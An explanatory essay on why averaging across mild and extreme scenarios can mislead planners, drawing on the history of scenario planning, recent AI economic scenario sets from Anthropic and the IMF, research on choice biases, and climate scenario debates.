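# Averaging across extreme AI scenarios when outcomes may be bimodal

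## What does it mean to average across AI scenarios?

Averaging across AI scenarios means taking several descriptions of how artificial intelligence could change the world and planning for something between them. Governments, companies and researchers often publish mild and extreme scenarios side by side, and many readers settle somewhere in the middle. Malcolm Murray, who writes about AI risk, objected to this habit in a 2026 column. Suppose that advanced AI either lifts economic growth to about 15% a year or leaves it at the usual 2%. Murray argues that nobody should expect the average of about 8%.

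Because growth compounds, these rates differ more than they appear to. An economy doubles in 35 years at 2% annual growth, nine years at 8%, and five years at 15%. A government that budgeted for 8% would collect far less tax revenue than it needed if growth were 2%, and would face change at nearly twice the speed it had prepared for if growth were 15%.

Murray's conclusion holds only if AI outcomes fall into two groups with little in between. Other people expect one broad spread of outcomes, and if they are right, 8% could be a sensible figure to plan around. The word "average" is also ambiguous, because people describe at least five calculations as taking the middle, and each can give a different number for the same scenarios.

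### Basic terms

Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, reviewed more than 400 full and partial definitions of "scenario" and found a good deal of agreement. A scenario is a possible and plausible story about the future that concerns forces outside the planner's organisation and belongs to a set of meaningful alternatives. One example is an account of how AI systems take over most office work by 2035 and how governments rewrite their tax codes in response. Someone who writes such a story is not necessarily claiming that it is likely. The IPCC (2023), the UN's climate science panel, describes its scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts".

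A scenario set is two or more scenarios published together to cover a range of possible outcomes. According to *Scenario forecasting*, a page in OTexts' forecasting textbook, planners usually present a best, a middle and a worst case, any of which may be unlikely.

A probabilistic forecast gives the chance that something will happen, such as "a 30% chance that growth passes 10% in some year before 2040". Calibration is how closely these probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days and it rains on about 70 of them, her 70% forecasts are well calibrated.

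The mean, median and mode each reduce a range of possible values to one. If someone gives a 60% chance to 2% growth and a 40% chance to 15% growth, her mean, which weights each value by its probability, is 7.2%. Her median, the value with half the probability on either side, is 2%, and so is her mode, the most likely value. If she swaps the two probabilities, the mean rises to 9.8%, while the median and mode both jump to 15%.

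A bimodal distribution has two separate peaks and less probability between them. On a commuter road, for example, many cars leave around eight in the morning and many around six in the evening, so the mean departure time is about one in the afternoon, when the road is fairly quiet. In a fat-tailed distribution, extreme values are likely enough to dominate the mean. Returns on start-up investments are the usual example, since one company in a hundred can earn more than the other ninety-nine together. A distribution can have either property without the other.

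### Where scenarios came from, and why they came without probabilities

The word "scenario" came from theatre and passed into film. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, used it for his hypothetical accounts of how a nuclear war might begin and unfold. Hollywood had by then replaced "scenario" with "screenplay", and in a story that Spaniol and Rowland repeat, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the older word to Kahn because "screenplay" did not sound dignified enough. Kahn liked it because it emphasised making up a story more than forecasting. Millett (2009) writes in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* that Kahn's accounts convinced the US Air Force in the 1950s that different sequences of events could lead to many different endings, some desirable and some not.

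Pierre Wack, an economist at Royal Dutch Shell's French company, brought the method into business around 1970. Shell then planned with a computer-driven system that looked six years ahead and assumed conditions would continue as before. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) argued that such forecasts are dangerous because they are so often right. They work while the world stays the same but fail when a large shift makes a whole strategy obsolete. In September 1972, his team presented Shell's top managers with scenarios in which oil supply broke down in 1975. The actual crisis came in autumn 1973.

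Neither man wanted to attach probabilities to scenarios. Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, told critics who found scenarios too far from reality that analysts do not use them to predict. He argued more carefully in *Choosing a Perspective on the Future* that the uncertainty of a dice throw or a horse race differs in kind from that of an unexplored continent. At the races, one can work out or intuit reasonable odds. The unexplored continent is an extreme case, where the observer is like a bettor who does not know which horses are running, or even what would count as winning, and a subjective probability describes little except the person who holds it. But Kahn thought that in some other situations, about all an analyst can usefully do is poll people of good judgement for their probabilities.

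Shell's objection was more technical. *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*, by Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde, says the company avoided probabilities because they presuppose a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, which nobody can draw up for a distant future that holds possibilities no one has imagined. Wack also had a psychological reason. He wanted managers to change their picture of how the oil market worked, and he feared they would see a scenario with a percentage on it as one more forecast. Millett adds a mundane reason from later practitioners, which is that a team can usually agree on which stories are plausible but rarely on how probable they are.

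Early scenario planners disagreed about whether to assign probabilities. Ian Wilson, who ran General Electric's first scenario project at about the same time, gave probabilities to his four futures for the American consumer market, and stopped only when he later worked with Wack. Two of Kahn's colleagues at RAND, Ted Gordon and Olaf Helmer, devised cross-impact analysis. In later versions, experts assign a starting probability to each of many factors, and an algorithm adjusts these probabilities for how the factors influence one another. This is probably why Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, say the American approach came to emphasise likelihood, although Kahn himself saw no value in it.

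Even Shell did not entirely avoid assigning probabilities to its scenarios. Wack writes that the 1972 scenarios with an oil crisis "emerged as the most likely outcome", which is a judgement of probability in words. Millett also reports an instruction from the Shell tradition that managers should consider all scenarios equally likely, so that they plan for each one separately. Taken literally, this gives each of three scenarios a probability of one third, and a reader can use those probabilities to calculate an average.

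### Five ways of taking the middle

An invented example shows how far apart the results can be. A scenario set contains a mild scenario with 2% annual growth, a middle one with 4% and an extreme one with 15%. Someone assigns them probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%. Separately, five forecasters each give a single growth figure: 2%, 2%, 3%, 12% and 15%.

| Operation | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
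| Choosing the middle scenario | the one between the extremes | 4% |
| Taking the midpoint of the extremes | (2 + 15) ÷ 2 | 8.5% |
| Averaging all scenarios with equal weight | (2 + 4 + 15) ÷ 3 | 7% |
| Averaging them by probability | 0.6 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.3 × 15 | 6.1% |
| Taking the median of a panel of forecasters | the third of five answers in order | 3% |

At 3% annual growth the economy doubles in 23 years, and at 8.5% it doubles in eight and a half, so two planners who both chose a "middle" growth rate could be preparing for quite different economies.

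Choosing the middle scenario requires ordering the scenarios from less to more, but no arithmetic. Unlike the calculations in the table, it also produces a world that somebody has thought through, with causes and consequences that are consistent with each other. But the people who wrote the scenarios decided which one went in the middle, and they may have had no view on its likelihood. By the mid-1970s Shell's planners commonly wrote three scenarios, and Wilkinson and Kupers report that managers then tended to pick a "middle way" as their best guess. From 1989 Shell normally wrote two. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), a summary of Wack's lessons, attributes the problem more narrowly to sets whose three scenarios all lie along a single dimension. Wack's own ideal was still three scenarios, with two describing different worlds and one based on what managers already believed, to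 show them how fragile those beliefs were.

The same summary also warns against the temptation to "split the difference" when there are only two scenarios, one optimistic and one pessimistic. The midpoint depends entirely on where the scenario writers set the extremes. Derbyshire and colleagues give the example of an imaginary mining company that sells metals for car batteries. Its planners decide that sales of electric cars in five years could plausibly be as low as 20 million or as high as 100 million, figures that just stand for "low" and "high". The midpoint is 60 million. If the planners had chosen 140 million as the high figure, the midpoint would have been 80 million, even though they had no new information about car sales.

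The company's second uncertainty is the interest rate, which could run from −2% to 15%. Combining the two factors gives a grid with four corners, and the planners write a story for each corner. The centre of the grid, at 60 million cars and a rate of 6.5%, has no story. It is a pair of numbers, and someone would still have to work out whether a coherent world fits them. Wack thought that good scenarios describe "different worlds, not different outcomes in the same world". One can average oil prices of $20 and $40 a barrel, but it is much less clear what it would mean to average a breakdown of supply with an abundance of it.

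Sometimes, though, scenario writers expect the outcome to be a blend of their scenarios. Shell's 1973 scenarios included two pure responses to an oil shock, one in which governments leave matters to the market and one in which they intervene. Wack's team called these archetypes and did not expect any country to follow one exclusively. They expected West Germany to lean towards the market and France towards the state. Readers of a set like this are meant to look between the extremes.

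Averaging scenarios with equal weights treats them as equally likely, even if some were included for other reasons. Shell's 1972 set of six scenarios included one, which the planners called "three-miracles", that was meant to be implausible. It assumed vast oil finds, producer countries willing to deplete their reserves for the benefit of consumers, and no wars or accidents to interrupt supply. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil at 30% in each oil province. If the finds were independent, the chance of success in just three provinces at once would be under 3%. Wack included the scenario to show managers how much had to go right for business to continue as usual, but an equal-weight average would have given it a sixth of the total weight.

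The result also depends on how the possibilities are divided into scenarios. Splitting the extreme scenario in the invented AI set into two versions, one with good regulation and one without, both with 15% growth, raises the equal-weight average from 7% to 9%. The set then has four members, so there is no single middle scenario. The midpoint stays at 8.5%.

Averaging by probability removes both problems, because an implausible scenario gets a weight near zero and the two versions of the extreme scenario share its 30%. But somebody must supply the probabilities, which Kahn and Wack declined to do. And the table's mean of 6.1% still matches none of the scenarios' growth rates. Someone certain of 6.1% growth would report the same mean as someone who thought that figure almost impossible.

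Derbyshire and colleagues retell an old example about tennis. Miss Julie knows everything about two players and concludes that they are evenly matched, so she gives each a 50% chance of winning. In another match, she knows only that one player is a professional and the other an amateur, but not which is which, so she again gives each a 50% chance. She should expect a close contest in the first match, but she can rule one out in the second, even though she can't tell who will win. The percentages are the same in both matches, so only her reasons for them show whether a middle outcome is likely.

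The median of a panel summarizes people's answers rather than scenarios. With an odd number of forecasters, it is always a figure that one of them gave, which is useful. With an even number, it is conventionally the midpoint of the two central answers, so if the panel has split into two camps of equal size, it falls in the gap between them. A near-even split also means that one changed answer can move the median a lot. In the invented panel, if one forecaster moves from 2% to 12%, the median rises from 3% to 12%, while the mean of the five answers rises only from 6.8% to 8.8%.

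A panel's median can also be wrong because its members all make the same mistake. Wack cites five prominent forecasters whose median prediction in the summer of 1981 was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% the next year, but it shrank by 1.8%. All the major forecasters had underestimated the recession, so the median's failure had nothing to do with two peaks.

Finally, each forecaster may have done some averaging before the panel met. Someone torn between 2% and 15% may well answer 8% when asked for one number. If every panelist did the same, the median would be 8%, which would look like a consensus on a future that none of them thought likely.

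## How do people read sets of AI scenarios in practice?

In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute, a research group at the AI company Anthropic, published three scenarios for the American economy in 2030. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) calls them modest, substantial and extreme change. *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's web page for general readers, compares the modest scenario to the arrival of the internet. In the substantial scenario AI matters more than the internet or the railways did, though people still do most knowledge work without it. In the extreme scenario AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work, meaning management, professional, sales and office tasks.

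The last column below is not part of the set. It gives each scenario a weight of one third.

| January 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Equal-weight mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, trillions of dollars | 34.1 | 36.3 | 44.4 | 38.3 |
| GDP growth, % a year | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 | 7.7 |
| Unemployment, % | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| Workers' share of national income, % | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 | 53.6 |
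| Cognitive workers' wages, % difference from an economy without AI | +0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 | −3.8 |

A reader who weights the scenarios equally therefore expects a GDP of $38.3 trillion, $2 trillion more than in the middle scenario. The midpoint of the two extremes is even higher, at $39.3 trillion.

The middle scenario lies so close to the modest one because the model multiplies several of its inputs. In the modest scenario, AI can affect 20% of the economy's tasks by 2030, and people use it for 20% of those, or 4% of all tasks. In the middle scenario, called substantial, the inputs are 30% and 40%, which gives 12% of all tasks. In the extreme scenario they are 50% and 60%, which gives 30%. The inputs rise in fairly even steps, but their product rises by eight percentage points and then by eighteen. AI also saves more time per task in each successive scenario, which widens the gap further.

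Averaging the inputs therefore gives a different answer from averaging the results. With average inputs, AI affects about 13% of tasks, while the average of the three results is about 15%. Nobody has run the model to see whether any economy would have both 7.7% growth and 6.8% unemployment, or what it would be like.

Other weights bring the mean back to the middle scenario without making that scenario more likely. Someone who rules out the substantial scenario and gives the modest one 79% and the extreme one 21% also gets a mean GDP of about $36.3 trillion.

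### What the authors say about likelihood

Korinek and colleagues write that their three scenarios "are not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them", and they think nobody can yet rule out any of the three. But they do compare each one with the existing literature. The modest scenario is close to an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects little from AI in the near term. The substantial scenario matches forecasts that banks and consultancies made in 2023. The extreme scenario lies well beyond these and is closest to studies of what would happen if AI could do nearly all human work. A reader could easily take these comparisons as a ranking by likelihood, with the most conventional forecasters behind the middle scenario, especially since the third is called "extreme".

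The outside economists who commented on a draft may also have favored the middle scenario. According to Anthropic, some felt the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and others felt the modest one understated what the data already show. Anyone who accepts both complaints is left with the middle scenario, although neither complaint is an argument for it.

Korinek and colleagues interpret today's evidence using the scenarios at either end of their range. AI use has grown quickly while its effects on employment have stayed small, and they think this means either that the modest scenario is under way or that something more extreme is just beginning. They add that these two possibilities call for very different policies. Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so a reader in 2026 has little data for choosing between them. Korinek told Brown (2026),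 in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, that the next year or two should show how fast capabilities and use are rising. His co-author Peter McCrory told her that people have some control over which future comes about. If he is right, estimating the probability of each scenario requires predicting policy as well as technology.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world economy and lends to governments in difficulty, published a set of its own a month later. The IMF's staff work from a baseline, a single forecast that the organisation treats as its main one, and in the October 2026 *World Economic Outlook* they measure how far each scenario departs from it. The Chinese business journalist 葛 (2026), in *专访IMF研究部世界经济主管*, an interview with the IMF economist Deniz Igan, reported the figures for AI:

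- **Strong returns.** AI spreads quickly and raises productivity. World GDP is 0.6% above the baseline in 2029, and inflation stays mild.
- **Capacity bottlenecks.** Asian manufacturers can't supply enough hardware, prices jump and the productivity gains come late. World GDP is 0.2% above the baseline in 2029. American inflation is 0.4 points higher by 2028, and the Federal Reserve raises interest rates by about 0.7 points more than it otherwise would.
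- **Market correction.** AI disappoints investors and American shares fall by 20%. World GDP is 1.1% below the baseline in 2028, with losses of 1.8% in the United States and 1.7% in Asia.

Bottlenecks is the middle scenario by GDP, and a central bank that prepared for it would get ready to raise rates. But its higher inflation comes from a hardware shortage that neither of the other scenarios has. The equal-weight mean of the three scenarios is about 0.1% below the baseline (an approximation, since the years differ), while Bottlenecks is above it.

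The two sets hardly overlap. The IMF's best case adds 0.6% to GDP, and Anthropic's mildest adds 1.6%. Some of the gap comes from what each team measured. The IMF's figures cover the whole world and start from a baseline that already includes the AI investment boom, whereas Korinek and colleagues compare the US economy with a hypothetical one without AI. Even so, someone who took the middle of the IMF's set would plan for a supply problem, while someone who took the middle of Anthropic's would plan for faster growth than the United States saw in the dot-com boom.

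The IMF also did not say which of its scenarios was most likely, and it stressed that the crash was not a forecast, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) in *全球豪赌AI，国际货币基金组织推演三种结局*. Igan's reason was that nobody knows what will happen in five or ten years, so governments should look for policies that do well in each case.

A set of scenarios can have a default even when it has no middle one. At an IMF workshop in December 2025, participants worked through two futures that both assumed rapid technical progress. In one, regulation, infrastructure and company habits slow the use of AI, and in the other it spreads quickly everywhere. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) summarise the discussion in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* and write that there is no single "baseline" AI future for policymakers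 to assume. They nevertheless call the slower future the "baseline scenario" and the faster one "runaway diffusion", labels that would lead most officials to budget for the slower one.

*Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, a 2025 article by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas economists Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr, plots scenarios for American income per person that are further apart. In one, AI makes growth slightly faster for a while. In another, machines surpass human intelligence and income shoots up. In a third, machines wipe out humanity and income drops to zero. Unlike the Anthropic team, Wynne and Derr commented on likelihood. They saw little evidence for giving either extreme much weight, so their scenario of slightly faster growth is close to a forecast. The midpoint of the two extremes doesn't describe a possible outcome, because income per person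 has no meaning once there are no people.

The British government's five scenarios for 2030 are hard to average for another reason: they can be ranked in more than one way. The Government Office for Science first published them in 2023 as planning tools and gave no probabilities. They are "Unpredictable Advanced AI", "AI Disrupts the Workforce", "AI 'Wild West'", "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge" and "AI Disappoints". They differ in how capable AI is, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. A ranking by capability would put "AI Disappoints" last, but a ranking by safety or by concentration of power would put a different scenario in the middle.

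### A survey that landed near the middle

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a new kind of job. They ran each person's answers through the model. The median result was GDP 8.6% above the path without AI, almost the same as the 8.3% in the substantial scenario.

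This supports the middle scenario less than it appears to, because the public's median answers to the individual questions do not describe that scenario. The median answer is between the substantial and extreme scenarios on what AI will be able to do, but slightly below the modest scenario on how often AI will work without a person. These high and low answers offset each other, and GDP comes out in the middle.

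People also disagreed widely. A quarter of the results were below 3% and another quarter were above 19%. Anthropic says about 10% of respondents were in line with the extreme scenario. On some questions, few people gave answers in the middle. About 30% expected AI to save no time, even on a task that suits it, and 49% expected it to cut the time by at least half. The median answer, a saving of about a third, fell between these groups, where only about a fifth of the answers lay. Similarly, 39% expected AI to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030 and 40% said it never would.

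The method may also have made the results less extreme. The survey had no questions about how many new tasks AI would create for people, or how quickly other employers would advertise more jobs. The authors set both at the substantial scenario's values for everyone, so a respondent with otherwise extreme expectations could not fully reproduce the extreme scenario. The calculation included only the 3,259 people, about 30% of the sample, who answered all five questions.

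The survey shows that a scenario with 5% growth is consistent with what the public expects. It can't show that such growth is likely, because respondents had no special knowledge of AI and nobody asked them about GDP. NPR (2026), in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy*, reported that the "average survey respondent projects a significant boost in productivity and economic growth". But the respondents had answered questions about tasks and job searches, and the economists had used a model to estimate growth from their answers.

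### Headlines prefer the extremes

Many news reports led with the extreme scenario or the spread between scenarios rather than the substantial scenario, which suggests that readers don't always drift to the middle. The Tom's Guide headline *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030* continued with "the economy gets 32% richer while workers get left behind", which happens only in the extreme scenario. The Indian outlet Mathrubhumi also opened with 15% growth and rising unemployment. Nolan's (2026) headline for *Fortune*, *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, emphasized the spread, and Brown's report for Axios likewise began with "radically different paths".

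Coverage of the IMF's forecast was similar. The Irish Times (2026) based its headline, *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy*, on the worst of the three AI scenarios. Lawder's (2026) Reuters article, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, led instead with the baseline of 3.1% growth.

The people behind a scenario set can do this too. Jack Clark of Anthropic, who directed the project, told NPR that growth on the scale of the extreme scenario would give governments options that are "unimaginable today", and that policymakers "should get ready to spend". His claim was conditional, since he was saying that governments will have the money if growth reaches that level. For a finance minister who does not know which scenario is coming, getting ready to spend is good advice only if the extreme scenario is fairly likely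 or getting ready costs little.

We can't infer from this what officials do after reading the news. Journalists need a striking result and planners need a number their colleagues will accept, so they may well read the same set of scenarios differently. The best evidence on planners is older and comes from Shell, where managers given three scenarios tended to settle on the middle one. Nobody seems to have tested whether officials do the same with AI scenarios.

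### How a single scenario became a date

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, has two endings, with no middle one for readers to choose. Both follow the same story, told almost month by month, in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027 and soon have systems far more capable than people. In one ending the companies keep racing and AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other they slow down and keep control.

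Many people read *AI 2027* as a prediction for that year because the year is in its title. When Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, later gave longer estimates, the *Guardian* reported in January 2026 that he had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. Others defended the scenario as an illustration and said that no one had ever committed to a date.

The authors' own statements fall between these accounts. They called the scenario their best guess at how events might go, which is more than an illustration. In November 2025 they added a note to the website saying that 2027 had been their modal (most likely) year at the time of publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they began writing and had moved to 2028 by publication.

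The mode and the median differ when the possible dates extend much further after the most likely year than before it. Suppose someone gives an event a 5% chance of happening before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 48% thinly over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that the event won't happen in 2027. She could honestly write a story set in 2027, but a reader who took that date as her prediction would badly misunderstand her beliefs.

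### Why the middle attracts people

Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied two habits that could explain the pull. The first is the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular when it lies between two others. In *Choice in Context*, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky (1992) asked 106 people to choose between a Minolta camera at $170 and a better one at $240. The group split evenly. A second group of 115 people could also choose a third camera, better still, at $470. In that group, 22% chose the cheapest camera, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive.

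With the third camera available, the $240 model's share rose from 50% to 72% among people who chose one of the original two, although neither of those cameras had changed. The third camera should have taken buyers from both, most of all from the $240 model, which it resembled more.

Simonson had found in an earlier paper, *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989), that the effect tended to be stronger when people expected to justify their choice to others. The middle option is easy to defend because it is neither the cheapest nor the most extravagant. An official who has to explain a budget to a committee is in much the same position.

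Unlike a buyer who picks the middle camera, an official who picks the middle scenario may not get what they chose. A compromise can be a good choice among products because it balances price against quality, but falling between two others does not make a scenario more likely. The effect applies to what people decide to prepare for, and it becomes an error when they go on to believe that the scenario they picked is the probable outcome.

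The second habit is that when people divide 100% among a list of possibilities, they tend to start from equal shares and adjust too little, so their answers depend on how the list divides the possibilities. Researchers call this partition dependence. In a well-known early demonstration, *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be to blame. With the full diagram, people gave "all other problems" about 8%. Another group saw a version without several of the main branches, including the starting and ignition systems. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%.

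*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) showed in five studies that the pattern cannot be fully explained by people forgetting possibilities they aren't shown. People leaned towards dividing probability equally among the options, whether these were separate events or ranges of a number. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but it remained even among leading experts in decision analysis.

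With AI scenarios, this habit can push a reader's expected figure past the middle scenario. Suppose a reader would, on reflection, give 70% to Anthropic's modest scenario, 25% to the substantial one and 5% to the extreme one. Her expected GDP is $35.2 trillion. If seeing three scenarios listed moves her halfway towards equal shares, her probabilities become about 52%, 29% and 19%, and her expected GDP rises to $36.7 trillion. Her probability for the extreme scenario almost quadruples only because it was one of the three listed.

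The two habits can therefore work against each other. The compromise effect would lead her to plan for $36.3 trillion whatever she believed about the extremes, while partition dependence leads her to overestimate the probability of an unlikely extreme. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether someone asks her to choose one scenario or to assign a probability to each.

### Why practitioners warn against three

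In *The Art of the Long View* (1991), Peter Schwartz, who worked at Shell after Wack, cautioned against ending up with three scenarios, though he admitted that planners often do. He warned that newcomers to the method would be tempted to treat the middle scenario as a forecast, much as Shell's managers had, and so lose the benefit of having several.

Like Wack, Schwartz was wary of assigning probabilities to scenarios, in his case because he thought people would take only the most probable one seriously. A reader who can't favour the middle scenario or weight the scenarios has to prepare for all of them, and a ministry with one budget can't do that in full.

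### When the middle is a reasonable default

Defenders of the middle case can reply that the fault lies with badly drawn sets of scenarios. A government has to put some growth figure into its budget, and if most outcomes lie in one broad cluster, a figure near the centre will usually be less wrong than one at either end. Much depends on how the writers chose their three cases. If they state that the middle case is their median, and that there is a 10% chance of an outcome below the low case and a 10% chance of one above the high case, then the middle case has a definite meaning and anyone can later check it against what happens.

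Such a set also allows a sensible average. Swanson's rule, a rule of thumb from oil exploration, gives weights of 30%, 40% and 30% to the low, middle and high cases. If Anthropic's three scenarios were cases of this kind, the expected GDP would be $38.1 trillion. That is still well above the middle scenario's $36.3 trillion, because the high case is much further from the middle than the low case is. A planner would use the middle figure if they cared about a typical outcome and the average if they cared about total tax revenue over many possible futures.

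Anthropic's set meets this standard only in part. For the share of tasks that AI can affect, Korinek and colleagues took the low end, the middle and a point near the high end of a published range of ratings, so the middle value has at least some published basis. They assumed the values for how widely people will use AI and how much time it will save by 2030. Agreement with older forecasts gives the substantial scenario some further support, but those forecasts date from 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs panels of forecasters, has instead asked people for the probabilities of its own slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, which helps readers judge whether the middle one is likely.

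Even a carefully built middle scenario can mislead planners if the set varies the wrong factor. In April 2026 the IMF replaced its usual baseline with a "reference forecast" that assumed a short war in the Middle East, and its *World Economic Outlook* added scenarios with a longer war. The war did last longer, and oil stayed above $100 a barrel. Yet Lawder reported that by October the IMF's growth forecast for the year about matched the most optimistic April scenario, because investment in AI had offset the energy shock. A planner who had chosen the middle scenario in April would have been too optimistic about the war and too pessimistic about growth.

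## What happened when climate scenarios were published without probabilities?

Climate researchers have published scenarios without probabilities for more than 25 years, long enough to see how people use them. In 2000 the IPCC released 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. Six teams of modellers had built them from four stories about how society might develop. The IPCC wrote that there was no single most likely or "best-guess" scenario, and that none of them represented a mean or median. In a summary, it called all 40 "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence". A hurried reader could easily take "equally valid" to mean "equally likely".

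Climate modellers then used the scenarios to project temperatures. In 2001 the IPCC reported that, without policies to limit climate change, the world would warm by 1.4°C to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100. A government planning sea defences needed to know how likely 5.8°C was, but couldn't tell from the range alone.

### The dispute of 2001

In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, the Stanford climatologist Stephen Schneider (2001) argued that anyone who wants to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. The IPCC (2007) later summarised the argument on his side, which was that if experts don't supply probabilities, decision-makers will inevitably supply their own, without the techniques experts use to control well-known biases. In *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019) recount an example Schneider used in 2002: telling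 policymakers that a meteorite could destroy the Earth is useless unless they are also told how probable that is.

In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) replied to Schneider two months later that researchers should study all the potential outcomes rather than try to guess which is most likely. Nakicenovic had co-edited the IPCC's scenario report. The case for their position rests on deep uncertainty, in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works and which numbers describe it. Under those conditions, an expert's probability may misrepresent how little anyone knows.

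Human choices cause most of the difficulty. Physicists can measure how carbon dioxide traps heat, but emissions in 2100 depend on laws and machines that don't exist yet. People may also change course because of a forecast. Kahn had made a similar point when he compared some futures to an unexplored continent.

*Uncertainty ranges for the IPCC SRES scenarios*, a chapter of a 2007 Dutch dissertation, took a middle way by estimating the range in which emissions would probably fall if the world followed each of the IPCC's stories. Climate researchers now routinely do the same for temperatures, giving a range of warming for each scenario. But someone building a sea wall still has to decide how much weight to give each story.

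### Equal weights

Fifteen days after Grubler and Nakicenovic's reply, the climate scientists Wigley and Raper (2001) published probabilities anyway, in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*. They noted that the IPCC had not named a most likely scenario, and they therefore assumed that the 35 scenarios they used were all equally likely.

They combined the scenarios with four other uncertainties: how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide, how much carbon the land and oceans absorb, how far airborne particles cool the planet, and how quickly heat moves into the deep ocean. They divided the distribution for sensitivity into 25 equally probable slices and each of the other three into five. Then they ran a simple climate model for every combination, 109,375 runs in all.

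The median warming was 3.1°C, and 90% of the results fell between 1.7°C and 4.9°C. Only 0.6% were above the IPCC's upper limit of 5.8°C. Someone who took the midpoint of the IPCC's range would have expected 3.6°C, which is at about the 70th percentile of this distribution.

Wigley and Raper also explained why the middle of the warming range should be more likely than either end. Warming depends on several separate factors, and it reaches an extreme only if most of them are extreme in the same direction. The total of ten dice is usually near 35 for the same reason. The argument is good as long as the factors are largely independent and their effects roughly add up.

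The weights on the emissions scenarios had a weaker basis, because they came from counting. The IPCC had sorted its scenarios into six groups, three of which belonged to one family, A1. Weighting the six groups equally would give A1 half of the total, while weighting the four families equally would give it a quarter. The most fossil-fuel-intensive group, one of the three in A1, would get a sixth of the weight under the first rule and a twelfth under the second.

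Wigley and Raper said that their assumption needed more investigation. They suspected that some of the high scenarios were too high, because governments would probably act against ozone pollution for reasons unrelated to climate. They also warned that the true range could be wider, because the scenarios did not cover every possibility and their model left out sudden climate changes. This openness is much of what Schneider had wanted from experts, but the probabilities came from a default assumption, and nobody had judged whether any of the four stories was likely.

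### How a high scenario became "business as usual"

In 2011 researchers published a new set of climate scenarios called the representative concentration pathways. The highest was RCP8.5, named after the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it produces in 2100. In this scenario, annual carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use rises fivefold.

Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* (2026) that the designers of RCP8.5 meant it as a worst case. The designers chose it from around the 90th percentile of the scenarios then available for a world without new climate policy. That percentile is a rank among published scenarios and does not mean that RCP8.5 had a 10% chance of happening. Many people nevertheless presented it as "business as usual", the most likely outcome if governments did nothing. Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication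 between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5. In *Emissions*, a commentary in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked colleagues to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome and argued that more realistic baselines would lead to better policy.

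*RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) defended the pathway because it matched total emissions to date within 1% and best fitted existing and announced policies up to the middle of the century. The match with past emissions is weak evidence about 2100, since scenarios start from the same history and take decades to separate. *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* (2020), a letter from researchers in New Zealand and the Netherlands and at RAND, revived the argument of 2001. It opposed basing climate risk assessments on either more realistic scenarios or assigned probabilities.

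The misreading also distorted how people judged progress. Measured against RCP8.5, policy and cheap clean energy would appear to have cut expected warming by about 1.7°C. Hausfather and colleagues instead compare today's path with the average no-policy scenario, which led to about 3.5°C, and estimate a cut of about 0.7°C. When scenario researchers dropped the highest pathway in 2026, President Trump posted that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The scenarios had not been projections, but people had called the highest one "business as usual" for years, which made the accusation easy to believe.

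### Asking experts for the missing probabilities

Ho and colleagues asked experts how likely different levels of emissions in 2100 were. They suspected that a direct question would produce poor answers, partly because of partition dependence, the tendency to spread probability evenly across whatever ranges are offered. So they split the possible emissions into six ranges and showed each expert all 15 pairs. For each pair, the expert moved a slider to show how much likelier one range was than the other, and the researchers calculated the probability distribution that best fitted the answers. Moving the boundaries between the ranges did not change the results significantly.

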